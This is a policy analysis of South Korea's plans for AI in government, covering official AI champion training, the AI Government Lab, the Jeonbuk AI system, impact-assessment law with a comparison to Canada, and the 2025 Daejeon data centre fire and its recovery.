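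That summer, Cho (2025) of the Korea Institute of Public Administration had proposed a much larger group in *The Government's AI Transformation*, a paper for the state research council. The paper suggested training 5% to 10% of all public servants as champions, or 50,000 to 100,000 people in a workforce of a million. Cho argued that officials who know the work can make AI more useful than outside suppliers can, and that their successes will make colleagues less afraid of failing. The paper gives no calculation for the percentages.

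The difference matters most to small offices. If a share s of all staff are champions, scattered at random, the chance that a team of n people includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If champions were spread randomly, a team of 15 would have a 26% chance of including at least one at the government's 2% share, 54% at 5% and 79% at 10%. Champions will probably cluster in digital departments, which would lower an ordinary team's chances.

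### Green, Blue and Black

The programme has three levels: Green and Blue (Asia Business Daily, *Seongnam City Accelerates AI-Driven Administrative Innovation by Producing 'AI Champions'*), and Black, the highest (ZDNet Korea).

| Certificate | Abilities it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Green | Making office work more efficient; planning or improving a service |
| Blue | Building AI services, using machine learning and the programming language Python |
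| Black | Solving advanced problems and spreading the use of AI through an organisation |

Participants choose a problem from their own work, build a solution and test it. They also learn data analysis and "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and AI writes the code. The courses seem to be short, since Sa Jin-woo, an official in the city of Seongnam, took Green in the September round and Blue in the November one. (The newspaper's English version calls Sa "Photo Woo", because 사진, the start of the name, is also the Korean word for photograph. Nobody seems to have checked the translation.)

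The ministry certified 267 officials in 2025 and had trained about 500 people by the end of July 2026, according to its work report. To reach 20,000 by the end of 2030, it would have to add about 370 a month, roughly eight times the rate since September 2025. Gwangyang had won 20 places on the courses by August, more than any other city, county or district. The ministry could reach its target faster by making the certificates easier to get, so the pass rates will be needed to interpret the total.

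The figure of 267 champions comes from ministry data given to a lawmaker. 김 (2026), in *[단독] 정부 AI 챔피언 267명 키웠는데…10명 중 4명은 ‘일반 업무’* reports that four in ten of them had general duties rather than jobs in AI, data or IT, and that the ministry had no guideline on where to place them. This is a problem if a champion has a post that leaves no time to build anything, but people in general duties are the ones who run into the problems worth solving. For example, Yoo Jong-hyeong, who earned a Blue certificate according to Edaily, leads the freight team at Namyangju city hall. Moving Yoo to an IT department would leave the freight team without its champion.

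### Basic training for everyone else

The August strategy also promised basic AI training for every official. A year earlier, *정부, 공공 AI 인재 2만명 키운다…"유능한 AI 민주정부 구현* (한, 2025) had described two separate government plans, one for specialists and another to help all staff use AI every day. The ministry has not announced a syllabus, a number of hours or a test for the compulsory course.

A smaller programme suggests what the training might include. In November 2026, 389 local officials finished a long course at the ministry's training institute for local government, with AI exercises adapted to their rank and to local problems (한, 2026, *AI로 지역 현안 해결한다…행안부, 지방공무원 389명 AI 역량 강화*). Cho likewise wanted separate training for senior staff on budgets, staffing and the risks of AI.

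Most officials will never build a tool, but nearly all will read AI-written text. They would probably benefit more from an afternoon spent looking for planted errors in a draft than from a lecture on how neural networks work.

### From problem to prototype

The AI Government Lab opened as a pilot on 3 July 2026, seven weeks before the strategy. It gives officials AI coding tools and a place to share what they make. Kim Yu-jin of the Foreign Ministry, for example, is preparing a program to compare receipts from overseas with the amounts staff typed into expense forms.

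An official with that problem would start by telling the coding tool to read the total on each receipt, find the matching form and flag any difference. The tool writes the code, and the official runs it on sample receipts. The first version might read a German total of 1.200,00 as 1.2, because Germans mark thousands with a dot and decimals with a comma. The official explains the mistake in plain words, the tool rewrites the code, and the official tests it again, repeating this until the results are right.

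The official then registers the project on the public GitLab, a site that stores code and a history of every change. The ministry wants each entry to include the code, the instructions given to the AI, the test results and a description of the data. If the official opens the project to others, someone at another agency who handles foreign receipts can comment on it or adapt a copy.

*Korea offers incentives to expand AI across government* (Yoon, 2026) reports that 2,073 public employees had registered as developers by 3 September. They had registered 770 projects, 376 of them open to other agencies. The number of projects had nearly doubled in three weeks, from the 405 reported in *공무원도 'AI 개발자'로…AI 프로젝트 한 달 만에 405개 나왔다* (한, 2026), of which 189 were open.

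The 405 projects are registered experiments, not finished tools, and a few enthusiasts account for many of them. Five officials named in the August report had 125 between them. Park Jeong-hwan, a division head at the Health Ministry, had 49.

The Lab runs mainly on the internet, separate from the internal network where officials work, so a prototype can't easily use real records. The ministry plans to extend it to the internal network in 2027 and raise its capacity from about 200 simultaneous users to 6,000. ETNews reports that in November the ministry was still reviewing the pilot to work out how much computing power the expansion would need, and that it aimed for full operation by the second half of 2027.

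### Jeonbuk AI

The best-documented tool built by an official is older than the Lab. Yun Seong-ho, who works on cloud computing for the south-western province of Jeonbuk, led the building of a chatbot and document system for the province's staff. *'전북AI'로 대통령상 받은 윤성호 주무관 "1년간 새벽 2시까지 작업* (남, 2026) is an interview about the project.

A June 2025 survey found that 64.3% of the 412 staff who responded were already using commercial AI at work through personal accounts, which could leak internal documents. Companies offered to build a private system for 1.2 billion to 5 billion won, but with small models that seemed unable to follow a research report. Yun Seong-ho decided that the province should instead buy a server and run a large open-weight model, which anyone can download.

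The province wanted four Nvidia chips but couldn't buy them in that quantity, so it bought an AMD server with 2.7 times the memory for the same money. Most free AI software is written for Nvidia chips, which made each step harder. A full disk once stopped the system without leaving any record of the cause. Searches for Korean documents failed until Yun Seong-ho measured the similarity scores and found that the search model worked mainly in English. Later, an AI coding tool shut the system down during office hours. The province now runs four copies of the system and restarts them one at a time.

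Jeonbuk AI opened in December 2025 and had cost about 300 million won. That figure is unlikely to include nearly a year of working until two in the morning, or all the help from 12 university students. Yun Seong-ho had been a web developer since 2001 and had studied AI at graduate school, so Jeonbuk AI is a poor guide to what someone could do after earning a Green certificate.

By the autumn of 2026, 4,726 employees, or 79.5%, had tried the system, and about half of the staff used it every month. It had 99 functions, but ordinary chat made up 85% of use, images 8.8%, Korean-language documents 1.7% and everything else 4.5%.

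Some of the rarely used functions may still be the most valuable. One helps ambulance crews judge how ill a patient is and choose a hospital. Emergency dispatchers also used the system to locate a caller with heart trouble, whom a crew reached within 40 minutes. (One rescue doesn't show how long it would have taken without AI.)

### What the ministry will reward

On 8 September 2026, two weeks after the strategy, the ministry took a follow-up plan to the Cabinet. *현장 공무원이 AI 혁신 주도"…행안부, 'AI 챔피언' 2만명 육성 지원* (남, 2026) gives the fullest account. Highly skilled AI champions already get extra points when they apply for early promotion. The ministry will add study opportunities, more money for training and cash bonuses for special achievements.

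The promotion points reward skill, which is easier to certify than usefulness, so a champion could earn them with a clever tool that nobody uses again. The bonuses could reward results, but the ministry has not announced how it will measure them. Judging by Jeonbuk AI's figures, counting projects or functions would be a mistake, and counting users would undervalue the ambulance tool.

Another drawback is that promotion usually moves officials to a new post, so the better a tool is, the sooner the person who understands it may leave.

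Prize money has been modest so far. A national contest for tools built by officials held its final on 25 November and offered 17.2 million won for 23 awards, an average of about 750,000 won each. *공무원들이 만든 AI 도구 1035개 한자리에…행정 혁신 도전* (한, 2026) reports that 1,035 teams from 287 agencies still entered, and that four in five participants worked outside IT departments. Prizes may therefore matter less than funding for the software officials need to build their tools. When the ministry surveyed 244 people at a briefing, 68% named the lack of a development environment and of paid AI subscriptions as a main difficulty.

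The plan also minimizes liability for officials whose experiments go wrong, provided they followed the set procedures and didn't act deliberately or with gross negligence. This is sensible, because officials who risk a disciplinary hearing over a failed prototype will avoid experimenting. But the protection depends on following the rules, and 59% of respondents in the same survey said the security rules were hard to apply. Officials can't be sure they are covered until they have the clearer rules that the ministry promised for the second half of 2026.

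### Who checks the code?

The September plan divides tools into three stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment | Officials build and test a prototype without project approval | In practice, the author |
| Operation | Staff use the tool for real work | The agency, which checks accuracy, security and privacy; the Interior Ministry manages tools that several agencies share |
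| Formal IT project | The agency turns a large tool or a public service into an ordinary project | The agency, under the usual rules for IT projects |

This is a reasonable division, since a receipt checker doesn't need the same scrutiny as a tool that helps to choose a hospital. The second stage is the weak point, because a county office may have nobody who can review a program, and the person who built it by vibe coding may not be able to read the code either. According to ETNews, IT companies at the September forum where Hwang spoke made a similar point and asked for security checks and clear standards before tools spread. These companies also want to sell the government the alternative, but their concern may still be valid.

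An undetected flaw in a shared project spreads to every agency that copies it. Test data is a particular danger, because an official in a hurry may try a program on a real list of applicants and then upload the whole folder, including the list. South Korean resident registration numbers have a fixed 13-digit format, so the Lab could scan each upload and block any file that seems to contain them. Ryu Seung-in, an official in Seoul's Gwangjin district, has already built a tool that can mask such numbers in documents.

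### When the author moves on

Korean officials change posts regularly. Yun Seong-ho told 남 that there was no obvious person to take over Jeonbuk AI, which needs new models and repairs every year, and that having one person run an AI system on top of an ordinary job is unsustainable. Many smaller tools probably have the same problem. The contest's 1,035 teams had 1,610 members in total, so at least 460 teams had only one member.

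The government knows about the problem in general, since one of the contest's set tasks was a tool for handing work over to a successor. (Somebody will have to hand that tool over too.)

Upkeep also decides whether a tool was worth building. If it takes b hours to build and m hours a month to maintain, and saves each of its u users t hours a month, the number of months it takes to repay the work is:

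b / (u × t − m)

Sa's tool for collecting departments' social media posts cuts a monthly job from 30 minutes to 3, which saves each user 0.45 hours a month. If the tool took 40 hours to build and needs two hours of upkeep a month, 50 users would recover that time in about two months. With four users or fewer, upkeep would take more time than the tool saves. The ministry should therefore be willing to close most of the Lab's projects and maintain the few that many offices use. It is considering formal development of the contest's winners in 2027, which would give those tools a budget and a team.

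Officials can also let outsiders help. Ryu, who studied business, not computing, published the document tool, kordoc, as open-source software that anyone can use and change. It converts files from the Korean word processor that government offices use into text that AI can read. By September, developers had copied the project 320 times. Ryu's other main tool connects AI assistants to Korean law and can check that a cited article exists, which would catch some of the invented citations that worry On-AI's users. On 6 December, ZDNet Korea reported that the AI company Anthropic had chosen Ryu for a programme that gives open-source developers six free months of its top personal plan.

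If Ryu stops maintaining the public code, other people can take over, but nobody is required to. In Jeonbuk, Yun Seong-ho has started a group of 13 employees who have built 13 tools of their own, and a successor may come from that group. Before putting any tool into daily use, an agency could require that a second, named official has already fixed a fault in it without the author's help.

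## What would an AI impact assessment check, and what does the law already require?

An AI tool used by an official can affect people who never see it, such as the applicants whose forms it sorts. 강 of Seoul Shinmun reports that the August strategy's safeguards are the impact assessment and the ethics standards. 김 of HuffPost Korea mentions only the standards, whose basic values include transparency and trust.

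The ministry has yet to announce most of the details that would decide whether an assessment changes anything.

| Question | Impact assessment | Ethics standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do they cover? | Not announced | AI work by staff of central agencies, local governments, public institutions and local public corporations |
| At what stage? | Not announced | Not announced |
| Who assesses? | Not announced | Staff assess themselves |
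| Does the public see the results? | Not announced | Not announced |
| Can a bad result stop a system? | Not announced | Staff get feedback and make adjustments; no power to stop a system announced |

The right-hand column describes a draft from 3 November 2025, nine months before the strategy. Financial News' *Government Establishes Six Principles of AI Ethics for the Public Sector* (2025) lists the principles as public interest, transparency, safety, fairness, accountability and privacy. The ministry attached more than 90 checklist items and planned courses on how to use them. It still had to consult academics and officials before finalising the text, so when the government promised ethics standards in August, it was mostly promising to finish this draft.

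Officials also have a second list, the seven national AI ethics principles that the Science Ministry announced on 24 August 2026, the day before the Cabinet meeting, to replace a set from 2020. Lee (2026), in *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics*, reports that they are a non-binding reference for everyone involved in AI, including government agencies. Five of them (privacy, fairness, accountability, safety and transparency) match the Interior Ministry's, and the other two are human-centredness and reliability.

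The experts quoted by Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, thought the national principles were closer to a declaration of values than to rules. A checklist can fix the principles' vagueness if its questions require evidence. An official who has spent three months building a tool will answer "yes" to "Is the system fair?" in good faith, but will find it harder to answer "What share of applicants over 75 did it reject in testing?" without doing the test.

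### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act's heaviest duties apply to high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if it can seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights and is used in a field listed in Article 2, such as drinking water, medical devices, hiring or lending. The list includes decisions by public bodies that affect people, such as who qualifies for a public service or what they must pay.

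Companies and agencies that provide high-impact AI have five main duties, which the official guideline for operators, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, sets out:

- Plan for risks and manage them.
- Explain the system's results, main criteria and training data, as far as the technology allows.
- Protect users.
- Have people supervise the system.
- Keep documents showing what they did.

The rule on impact assessment is much less strict. *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), the official guideline on these assessments, quotes Article 35 in full. Before offering a product or service that uses high-impact AI, a provider must "endeavour" to assess its effect on people's basic rights. A public body that wants to use such a product must give priority to those that have been assessed.

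So nobody has to complete an impact assessment. An agency that first considers an assessed product, then buys a cheaper one without an assessment, has probably complied with the law. The Interior Ministry could still use the Act as a starting point. Its enforcement decree describes what an assessment should contain, including who could be affected, which rights are at stake and how the provider will prevent or repair harm. The guideline adds a form, a completed example and advice for before, during and after the assessment.

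An agency's duties under the Act depend on its role. The Act calls providers "AI business operators", and the term can include public bodies. A ministry that offers citizens an AI consultation service could be an operator, and would have to tell people in advance that they are dealing with generative AI. But a district office that buys software to sort applications may be only a user. In that case most of the duties fall on the supplier, which has no contact with the applicants and doesn't decide how the office uses the results.

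The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Science Ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. That grace period could end in January 2027, just as the first of the strategy's consultation services are due. Its end won't make much difference to impact assessments, because a provider that skips one doesn't risk a fine. The Act's fines, of up to 30 million won, are for breaches such as failing to tell users about AI or ignoring a corrective order.

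### Decisions that no official makes

An older law, the General Act on Public Administration, is stricter than the AI Basic Act about full automation. Article 20 lets an agency make a decision with a fully automated system, including an AI system, only where a statute provides for it. It forbids full automation of decisions that involve discretion.

If a statute gives a fixed monthly allowance to every child under a certain age, the office has no discretion once it knows the child's age and address, so the National Assembly could pass a law letting a computer grant the allowance. But if the statute says that a mayor "may" help a family in hardship, someone has to weigh that family's circumstances, and a fully automated system isn't allowed to make the decision, even if its decision would be good.

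These cases can be hard to separate. An office may have to grant a single-parent benefit to everyone who qualifies, yet qualifying can depend on whether a former partner still lives in the home. The office has no discretion over the result, but it must settle a difficult question of fact from evidence such as toothbrushes and electricity bills. As worded, Article 20 would allow a statute to let a machine decide that question.

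The Personal Information Protection Act has separate rules on automated decisions, in force since March 2024. Under Article 37-2, people can refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights or duties, unless it rests on their consent, a contract or certain legal requirements. They can also ask for an explanation of any fully automated decision. The organisation must normally respond to such requests, for example by explaining the decision or having a person reconsider it.

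The article does not cover automated decisions that agencies make under Article 20 of the General Act. A citizen can therefore invoke it when a public corporation automatically rejects their job application, but not when an agency lawfully uses an automated system to refuse them a benefit.

A reasonable argument for this exclusion is that someone refused a benefit already has remedies that a rejected job applicant lacks. The agency normally has to give reasons, and the citizen can file an objection within 30 days, then appeal or sue. A right to refuse the automated decision would also be odd where the rules allow only one answer, since an official would have to reach the same one. But the agency's reasons may not be detailed enough to reveal a mistake. A citizen told "Your household income exceeds the limit" may have no way to see that the system wrongly counted a brother's salary.

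Both statutes apply only to *full* automation, so if an official looks at the computer's recommendation and presses "approve", the agency can say that a person decided. The privacy regulator's guidance rightly treats a purely formal human step as no human step, but a citizen would have trouble proving what the official did. Officials also tend to check less as their tools improve, so an agency's review could start out real and become a formality without anyone intending it.

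South Korea already requires one assessment that covers many government systems. Under Article 33 of the Personal Information Protection Act, public institutions must assess the privacy risks of large databases, such as those holding records on a million people or sensitive data on 50,000. An accredited assessor carries out the assessment, and the institution sends the result to the Personal Information Protection Commission. On 30 July 2026, the Commission also announced guidelines on practical privacy measures for AI in the public sector (PIPC, 2026).

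This is a useful precedent for who should do the assessment and who should see the result. But it covers only part of the problem, because a system can protect everyone's data and still rank the wrong families at the bottom of a list.

### How Canada scores a system

Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to assess automated decision systems under a directive from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees government administration. The directive covers systems that make decisions about people or help officials make them, so a system is still covered if an official signs off on the decision.

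The department fills in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The risk questions ask, for example, what kind of decision is involved, whether the people affected are vulnerable, where the data came from, and how long a wrong decision would hurt someone. Each answer carries points, and the first step is to express the total as a share of the maximum:

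raw impact score = risk points / maximum risk points × 100%

The department then scores its precautions, such as consulting the people affected, testing for bias and keeping a way to override the system. If these earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool cuts the raw impact score by 15%:

final score = 0.85 × raw impact score

If they earn less, the raw score does not change. The final score puts the system at one of four levels, each with its own duties.

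| Level | Score | Expected effect on people | Final decision | Outside review | Approval to operate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief | Can be automatic | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | Can be automatic | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A person | At least one expert | The department's most senior official |
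| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person | At least two experts | The Treasury Board |

The department must publish the result before using the system and update it when the system's functions change. At Level III, anyone refused a benefit must receive an explanation with the decision.

Tying duties to a score is the best feature of the Canadian method. A department knows before it builds anything that a higher-risk design will need a senior official's approval and a human decision-maker, so it has a reason to choose a safer one. A minor tool needs only an afternoon of paperwork.

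The 15% discount is harder to defend. A system with a raw score of 57% is at Level III. Good enough precautions lower its final score to 0.85 × 57, or about 48%, which is Level II. The department then no longer needs a person to make the final decision, even though a wrongly refused applicant could be harmed just as much. Any raw score from 51% to about 58% can drop from Level III to Level II this way. A Korean version could let precautions reduce the paperwork but still require a person to make the final decision.

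Departments also score themselves, and a department that wants to launch a system soon has an interest in a low score. Publication is the main check on this. By the end of 2025, departments had posted a few dozen assessments, while a new federal register listed more than 400 AI systems. Many of those systems translate text or sort images and don't help decide anything about a person, so the gap doesn't prove widespread evasion. But an outsider can't easily tell which systems should have had an assessment.

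The directive applies whether or not the software counts as AI, and Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why that matters. From 2015, the Australian government looked for overpaid benefits using simple software that spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months and then claimed benefits while unemployed appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those with no work. The government unlawfully claimed more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars from over 430,000 people. A Korean assessment limited to AI would probably not cover such software, even though a single question about the legal basis for averaging might have exposed the fault.

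### The Human Rights Commission's questions

The National Human Rights Commission of Korea, an independent state body that investigates rights violations and advises the government, published its own assessment tool in May 2024. The tool has 72 questions in four stages: planning and preparation, analysis and evaluation, improvement and remedy, and disclosure and monitoring. The Commission advised the Science Ministry to promote its use for every AI system that public institutions develop or buy, and for high-risk private systems, until the law required assessments.

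The Commission's tool is closer to an investigation than the Canadian questionnaire, which produces a score. The assessor identifies the people at risk, works out which of their rights the system could harm and how badly, and then plans what to do about it. This takes longer, but the assessor can find dangers that a points system doesn't cover. The remedy stage is also valuable in South Korea because people there have weak claims when an official system misleads them, as with the shop owner who relied on a chatbot's tax advice.

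The two methods would work well together. The Interior Ministry could use a short scored questionnaire to sort systems by risk, then apply the Commission's 72 questions to the riskiest ones. Applying all 72 to a tool that collects departments' social media posts would waste time, and officials would learn to copy their answers from the previous form.

### Two welfare assistants

The mother going back to work in March, who asked about child-minding late at night, could encounter two different systems. One answers her question and links to the form. The other ranks her application and 99 others for the 40 places the district can offer, and an official then approves the list.

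| Rule | Assistant that informs | Assistant that ranks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Basic Act | The operator must disclose the AI; probably not high-impact | Probably high-impact if the ranking in effect settles who gets a place |
| General Act on Public Administration, Article 20 | No decision, so it doesn't apply | Full automation forbidden if the choice involves discretion |
| Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | No decision, so no right to refuse or to an explanation of one | Probably no rights if an official really decides; arguable if approval is a formality |
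| Canada's directive, for comparison | Probably outside it | Covered, even when an official decides |

An assessment of the ranking system should first establish whether the district needs it. An official can read 100 applications in a few days, and applicants could more easily check a published points system that gives set points for being a single parent or having a disabled child. If the district still wants AI, the assessor should find out what data the system was trained on. A system trained on past allocations, the obvious source, would learn to repeat the office's old habits.

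The next step is to test the system. Suppose that 80 of the households have parents in regular jobs and 20 have parents who do irregular work, such as deliveries. The system gives places to 36 of the 80 (45%) and 4 of the 20 (20%). This gap looks bad for the second group, but it doesn't yet prove unfairness, because the two groups may differ in how much they need help.

To find out, experienced caseworkers read all 100 applications without seeing the ranking and judge that 40 households urgently need a place. Of these, 30 have regular jobs and 10 don't.

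| Households in urgent need | Number | Given a place by the system | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular work | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Irregular work | 10 | 3 | 30% |

Now the problem is clear. The system finds nine in ten of the urgent cases in one group and three in ten in the other, perhaps because riders can't supply a standard payslip and it treats a missing document as a sign of a weak claim. Yet it agrees with the caseworkers on 80 of the 100 households, so a supplier could truthfully advertise 80% accuracy. (A real test would need several years of applications, since ten households are too few to be sure of anything.)

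The official's approval might not catch this, because someone who sees only the top 40 names will find plausible families and no obvious mistakes. The seven riders' households in urgent need are further down the list, where the official has no reason to look. A useful assessment would require the district to show officials a sample of the applicants who lost out, and to let them change the order without writing a long justification.

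The assistant that only gives information falls outside nearly all of these rules, although a wrong answer can still discourage the mother from applying. The most useful thing to check for this system is what people do after reading its answers. The ministry could phone a few hundred users, with their permission, and count how many gave up on a benefit they could have received. It would also want to check whether the assistant discourages some groups more than others.

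Both systems change after launch as the supplier updates the model, the Assembly changes the rules, and applicants learn which words help. An assessment that an agency never updates would soon be out of date. Speakers at a Seoul forum in October 2026 called for agencies to check risks before adopting AI, watch for problems once it is running, and use what they find to improve the rules (정, 2026, *AI 도입보다 중요한 건 신뢰*).

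### How strict should the duties be?

Civil-society groups want binding rights for people affected by AI. The day after the AI Basic Act took effect, Minbyun (an association of human-rights lawyers) and other groups complained in a joint statement that the Act protects "users", who are often hospitals, banks and public institutions, but offers little to patients, borrowers and citizens. They also objected that a system could fall outside the high-impact rules if a human is involved. At a public debate on the national ethics principles on 14 August 2026, civil society asked for protection of basic rights and a procedure for people who suffer harm, according to 김 of ZDNet Korea.

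Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the Science Ministry, argued at the same debate that the AI Basic Act already sets legally binding rules, and that society also needs minimum standards everyone can agree on. 최 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*, reports that the ministry received 116 written comments on its first draft of the AI ethics principles and added accountability as a separate principle in response. The ministry also plans a commentary, self-check lists for companies and teaching materials. These reasonably address the complaint that the principles were vague, but they don't provide a remedy for a person who has lost a benefit.

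The Human Rights Commission shares much of the groups' concern. In 2023 it opposed a principle in an earlier AI bill that would have allowed new AI first and regulated it later, and called for human rights impact assessments. It later criticised the AI Basic Act's decree for leaving unclear which systems count as high-impact. The government has less excuse for being unclear about its own systems, because it can find out what its agencies run. Across the economy as a whole, nobody can list every dangerous use in advance, and a long list would catch harmless software too.

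Companies mostly worry about cost and uncertainty. When Startup Alliance, which supports young companies, surveyed 101 AI startups before the Act took effect, only 2% had a plan for complying. At the August debate, companies asked for concrete guidance and help applying it. A small supplier has reason to fear that each of South Korea's more than 200 cities, counties and districts will send it a different form.

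Suppliers and districts could share the work of an assessment without weakening it. A supplier could document its model once in a standard format, and each district would add only local details, such as its data, its applicants and how its officials use the output. Strict duties for government AI also need not apply to a company selling photo filters. 김 (2023), in *정부 및 공공영역의 인공지능 활용 확산을 위한 법적 과제*, a legal paper from Korea University, argues that government use carries higher risks than private use because it affects administration and services to the public. Families also can't take a benefit claim to another welfare ministry if they distrust its software, the way they could switch banks.

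The case for a compulsory assessment with published results is strongest for systems that help decide who gets a benefit, a permit or a penalty, because mistakes there can do serious harm and people cannot turn to another provider. The assessor should be independent of the team that built the system, and preferably of the Interior Ministry's AI office too, since its staff will want to report how many services they have launched. A lighter check would be enough for tools that tidy minutes or collect posts.

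### Where the law could change

Members of the current National Assembly and the government introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee responded with a legislative framework for ministries to follow (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*).

The framework sorts AI laws into four areas: developing AI, spreading its use through other industries, ensuring safety and trust, and preventing misuse. It also gives ministries four directions:

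- Build legislation around the AI Basic Act.
- Fill gaps in the law on defence and security.
- Make the rules more predictable for businesses.
- Respond at once when AI causes harm.

Ministries should consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, wants companies to be able to predict the rules and the public to feel safe, according to 조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*. The preference for amendments is sensible, because an agency with a new chatbot already has to read three statutes to learn its duties. It also makes ministries less likely to propose a separate law on government AI, though individual members of the Assembly can still do so.

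강 of ETNews reports that Hwang, who runs the Interior Ministry's AI government office, included legislation among the foundations the ministry intends to rework. OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation* says the Act on the Promotion of Data-Based Administration is already being revised to let agencies use data for AI. That revision would be a natural place to require agencies to take more care with the data.

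A small amendment to Article 35 of the AI Basic Act could require public bodies to complete an impact assessment. Under the current article, providers need only "endeavour" to carry one out, and government buyers must give priority to products that have been assessed. The amendment could also cover agencies that use high-impact AI on people's cases, regardless of who built the system. Both changes would fit the committee's preference for amending existing law, and neither would add a duty for companies that don't sell to the state.

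Even a compulsory assessment is hard to enforce when nobody outside government knows which AI systems exist. The OECD found that South Korea has no complete, up-to-date public list of government AI projects, and agencies don't have to publish theirs. The United States requires agencies to update their AI inventories at least once a year. The Dutch register is voluntary, but its entries list each algorithm's purpose, the data it uses, whether it makes decisions or only informs them, and whom to contact.

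Much of the work for a Korean list may already be done. In 2025 the National Intelligence Service, which handles government cybersecurity, began surveying the AI projects of central ministries, large local governments and public institutions for 2023 to 2027. The survey was meant to inform security policy, and some entries would have to stay secret. The government could publish the rest, with a link to each system's assessment or a note that it has none.

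## Can the government's data and computer systems support the plan?

A fire that began in one computer room on the evening of 26 September 2025 stopped 709 South Korean government systems, and the government took 95 days to restore them all. The room was in the Daejeon centre of the National Information Resources Service, the Interior Ministry agency that runs computers for much of the state. A year later, Interior Minister Yun said that AI democratic government depends first of all on services that don't stop, according to *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026).

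### How one room stopped 709 systems

Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from the computer rooms to the basement so that a battery fire couldn't reach the servers. One battery sparked and set the room on fire. The National AI Strategy Committee's February 2026 review traces the problem to 2012. The centre had opened in 2005 with a separate battery room, but put batteries beside the servers after it adopted cloud computing. After a battery fire at a private data centre took KakaoTalk offline in October 2022, the government tightened the rules for companies but didn't start moving its own batteries until 2024.

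The fire destroyed one room. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that it directly hit 96 core systems. Most of the others stopped because the building lost its cooling, and servers overheat without it. Staff shut everything down overnight and couldn't restart the undamaged rooms until they had repaired the air conditioning, then the network and security equipment. Officials first counted 647 stopped systems, but the full list was on a system that had also stopped, and they corrected the number to 709 about two weeks later.

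Another centre could have taken over if the service had been running its systems at two sites at once, but none were set up that way. In March 2024, one agency had asked for a backup of a top-grade system, and the service replied that it couldn't build one until it had settled its policy. Officials also lost 858 terabytes of work files stored on G-Drive, which had no outside copy.

State auditors reported in September 2026 that contractors had illegally passed the battery work to unregistered companies, which didn't fully cut the power, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). The service had no target recovery time for each class of system, so its staff started with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. The recovery manual was on a PC, according to the headline of 김 (2026), *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은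 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*.

Five months before the fire, an official at the centre turned away fire-safety inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The auditors estimated the total damage at 351.1 billion won, about six times the service's figure of 59.7 billion, which left out the wider costs to society.

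Most of these were management failures, which better software wouldn't have prevented. The service ran the machines while each ministry ran its own programs, so nobody managed the risks to both. The service also depended on about 1,000 contract staff, more than three times its number of officials.

### Backup sites and private clouds

The government has since graded all 15,033 public information systems by how much an outage would hurt people. In 2025, some vital systems had low grades because they had few users, according to *공공 정보시스템 1.5만개 등급 확정…DR 큰 장 선다* (최, 2026). A system can be vital even with few users, such as one that matches donated organs to patients. Most of the examples below come from the Committee's review, and the final grades of some systems may differ.

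| Grade | Examples | Target for restarting | Backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Resident registration, Government24 | Within 1 hour | Two sites run at the same time |
| A2 | Bokjiro, the welfare website | 3–12 hours | A standby system at a second site |
| A3 | Onnara, the officials' document system | 1–5 days | Live copy of the data; servers start later |
| A4 | Agency websites | Within 3 weeks | Copies stored elsewhere |

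The grades exist because of cost. The Committee's plan allowed 212 billion won for 13 systems that would run at two sites, or about 16 billion each. It allowed 94 billion won for live copies of the data in another 121 systems, or less than 0.8 billion each.

Running at two sites also limits how far apart they can be. If the main site waits for the other to confirm each change, every change takes longer by at least:

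delay = 2 × distance / speed of light in fibre

Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so the round trip to a backup site adds half a millisecond if the site is 50 kilometres away and three milliseconds if it is 300 kilometres away. A program that makes hundreds of changes in a row would slow down noticeably at the longer distance. But an earthquake is more likely to damage both sites if they are close together.

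The recovery time targets were contentious. In January 2026 the Interior Ministry argued that the faster targets proposed by the Committee's task force suited private clouds, but that older systems need time to move and reconnect equipment. In February a member of the task force objected that the ministry's own targets of 12 hours and five days were too slow for a cloud service and hard to meet on older systems, because buying replacement servers under government purchasing rules takes a long time. Both may be right, which is a reason to replace the old systems before promising fast recovery.

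| Reform | Position by autumn 2026 | Next deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separating batteries from servers | Finished at Daejeon in January; 56 of 1,459 facilities nationwide still had to do it | None announced for the 56 |
| Backups for 13 leading Daejeon systems | Building due to start in October | Mid-2027 |
| Backups for 121 other Daejeon systems | In preparation | Data copies by mid-2027, servers by 2028 |
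| Moving systems to private clouds | First 50 chosen | March 2027 for the 50; up to about 250 more during 2027 |
| Closing the Daejeon centre | Talks with KT, Naver and NHN Cloud about a replacement | Detailed plan by March 2027, closure by 2030 |

The Committee's plan scheduled the 134 backups for 2026, so they are at least six months late. The five consultation services are due to start in 2027, when some of the systems they rely on may still have no working backup.

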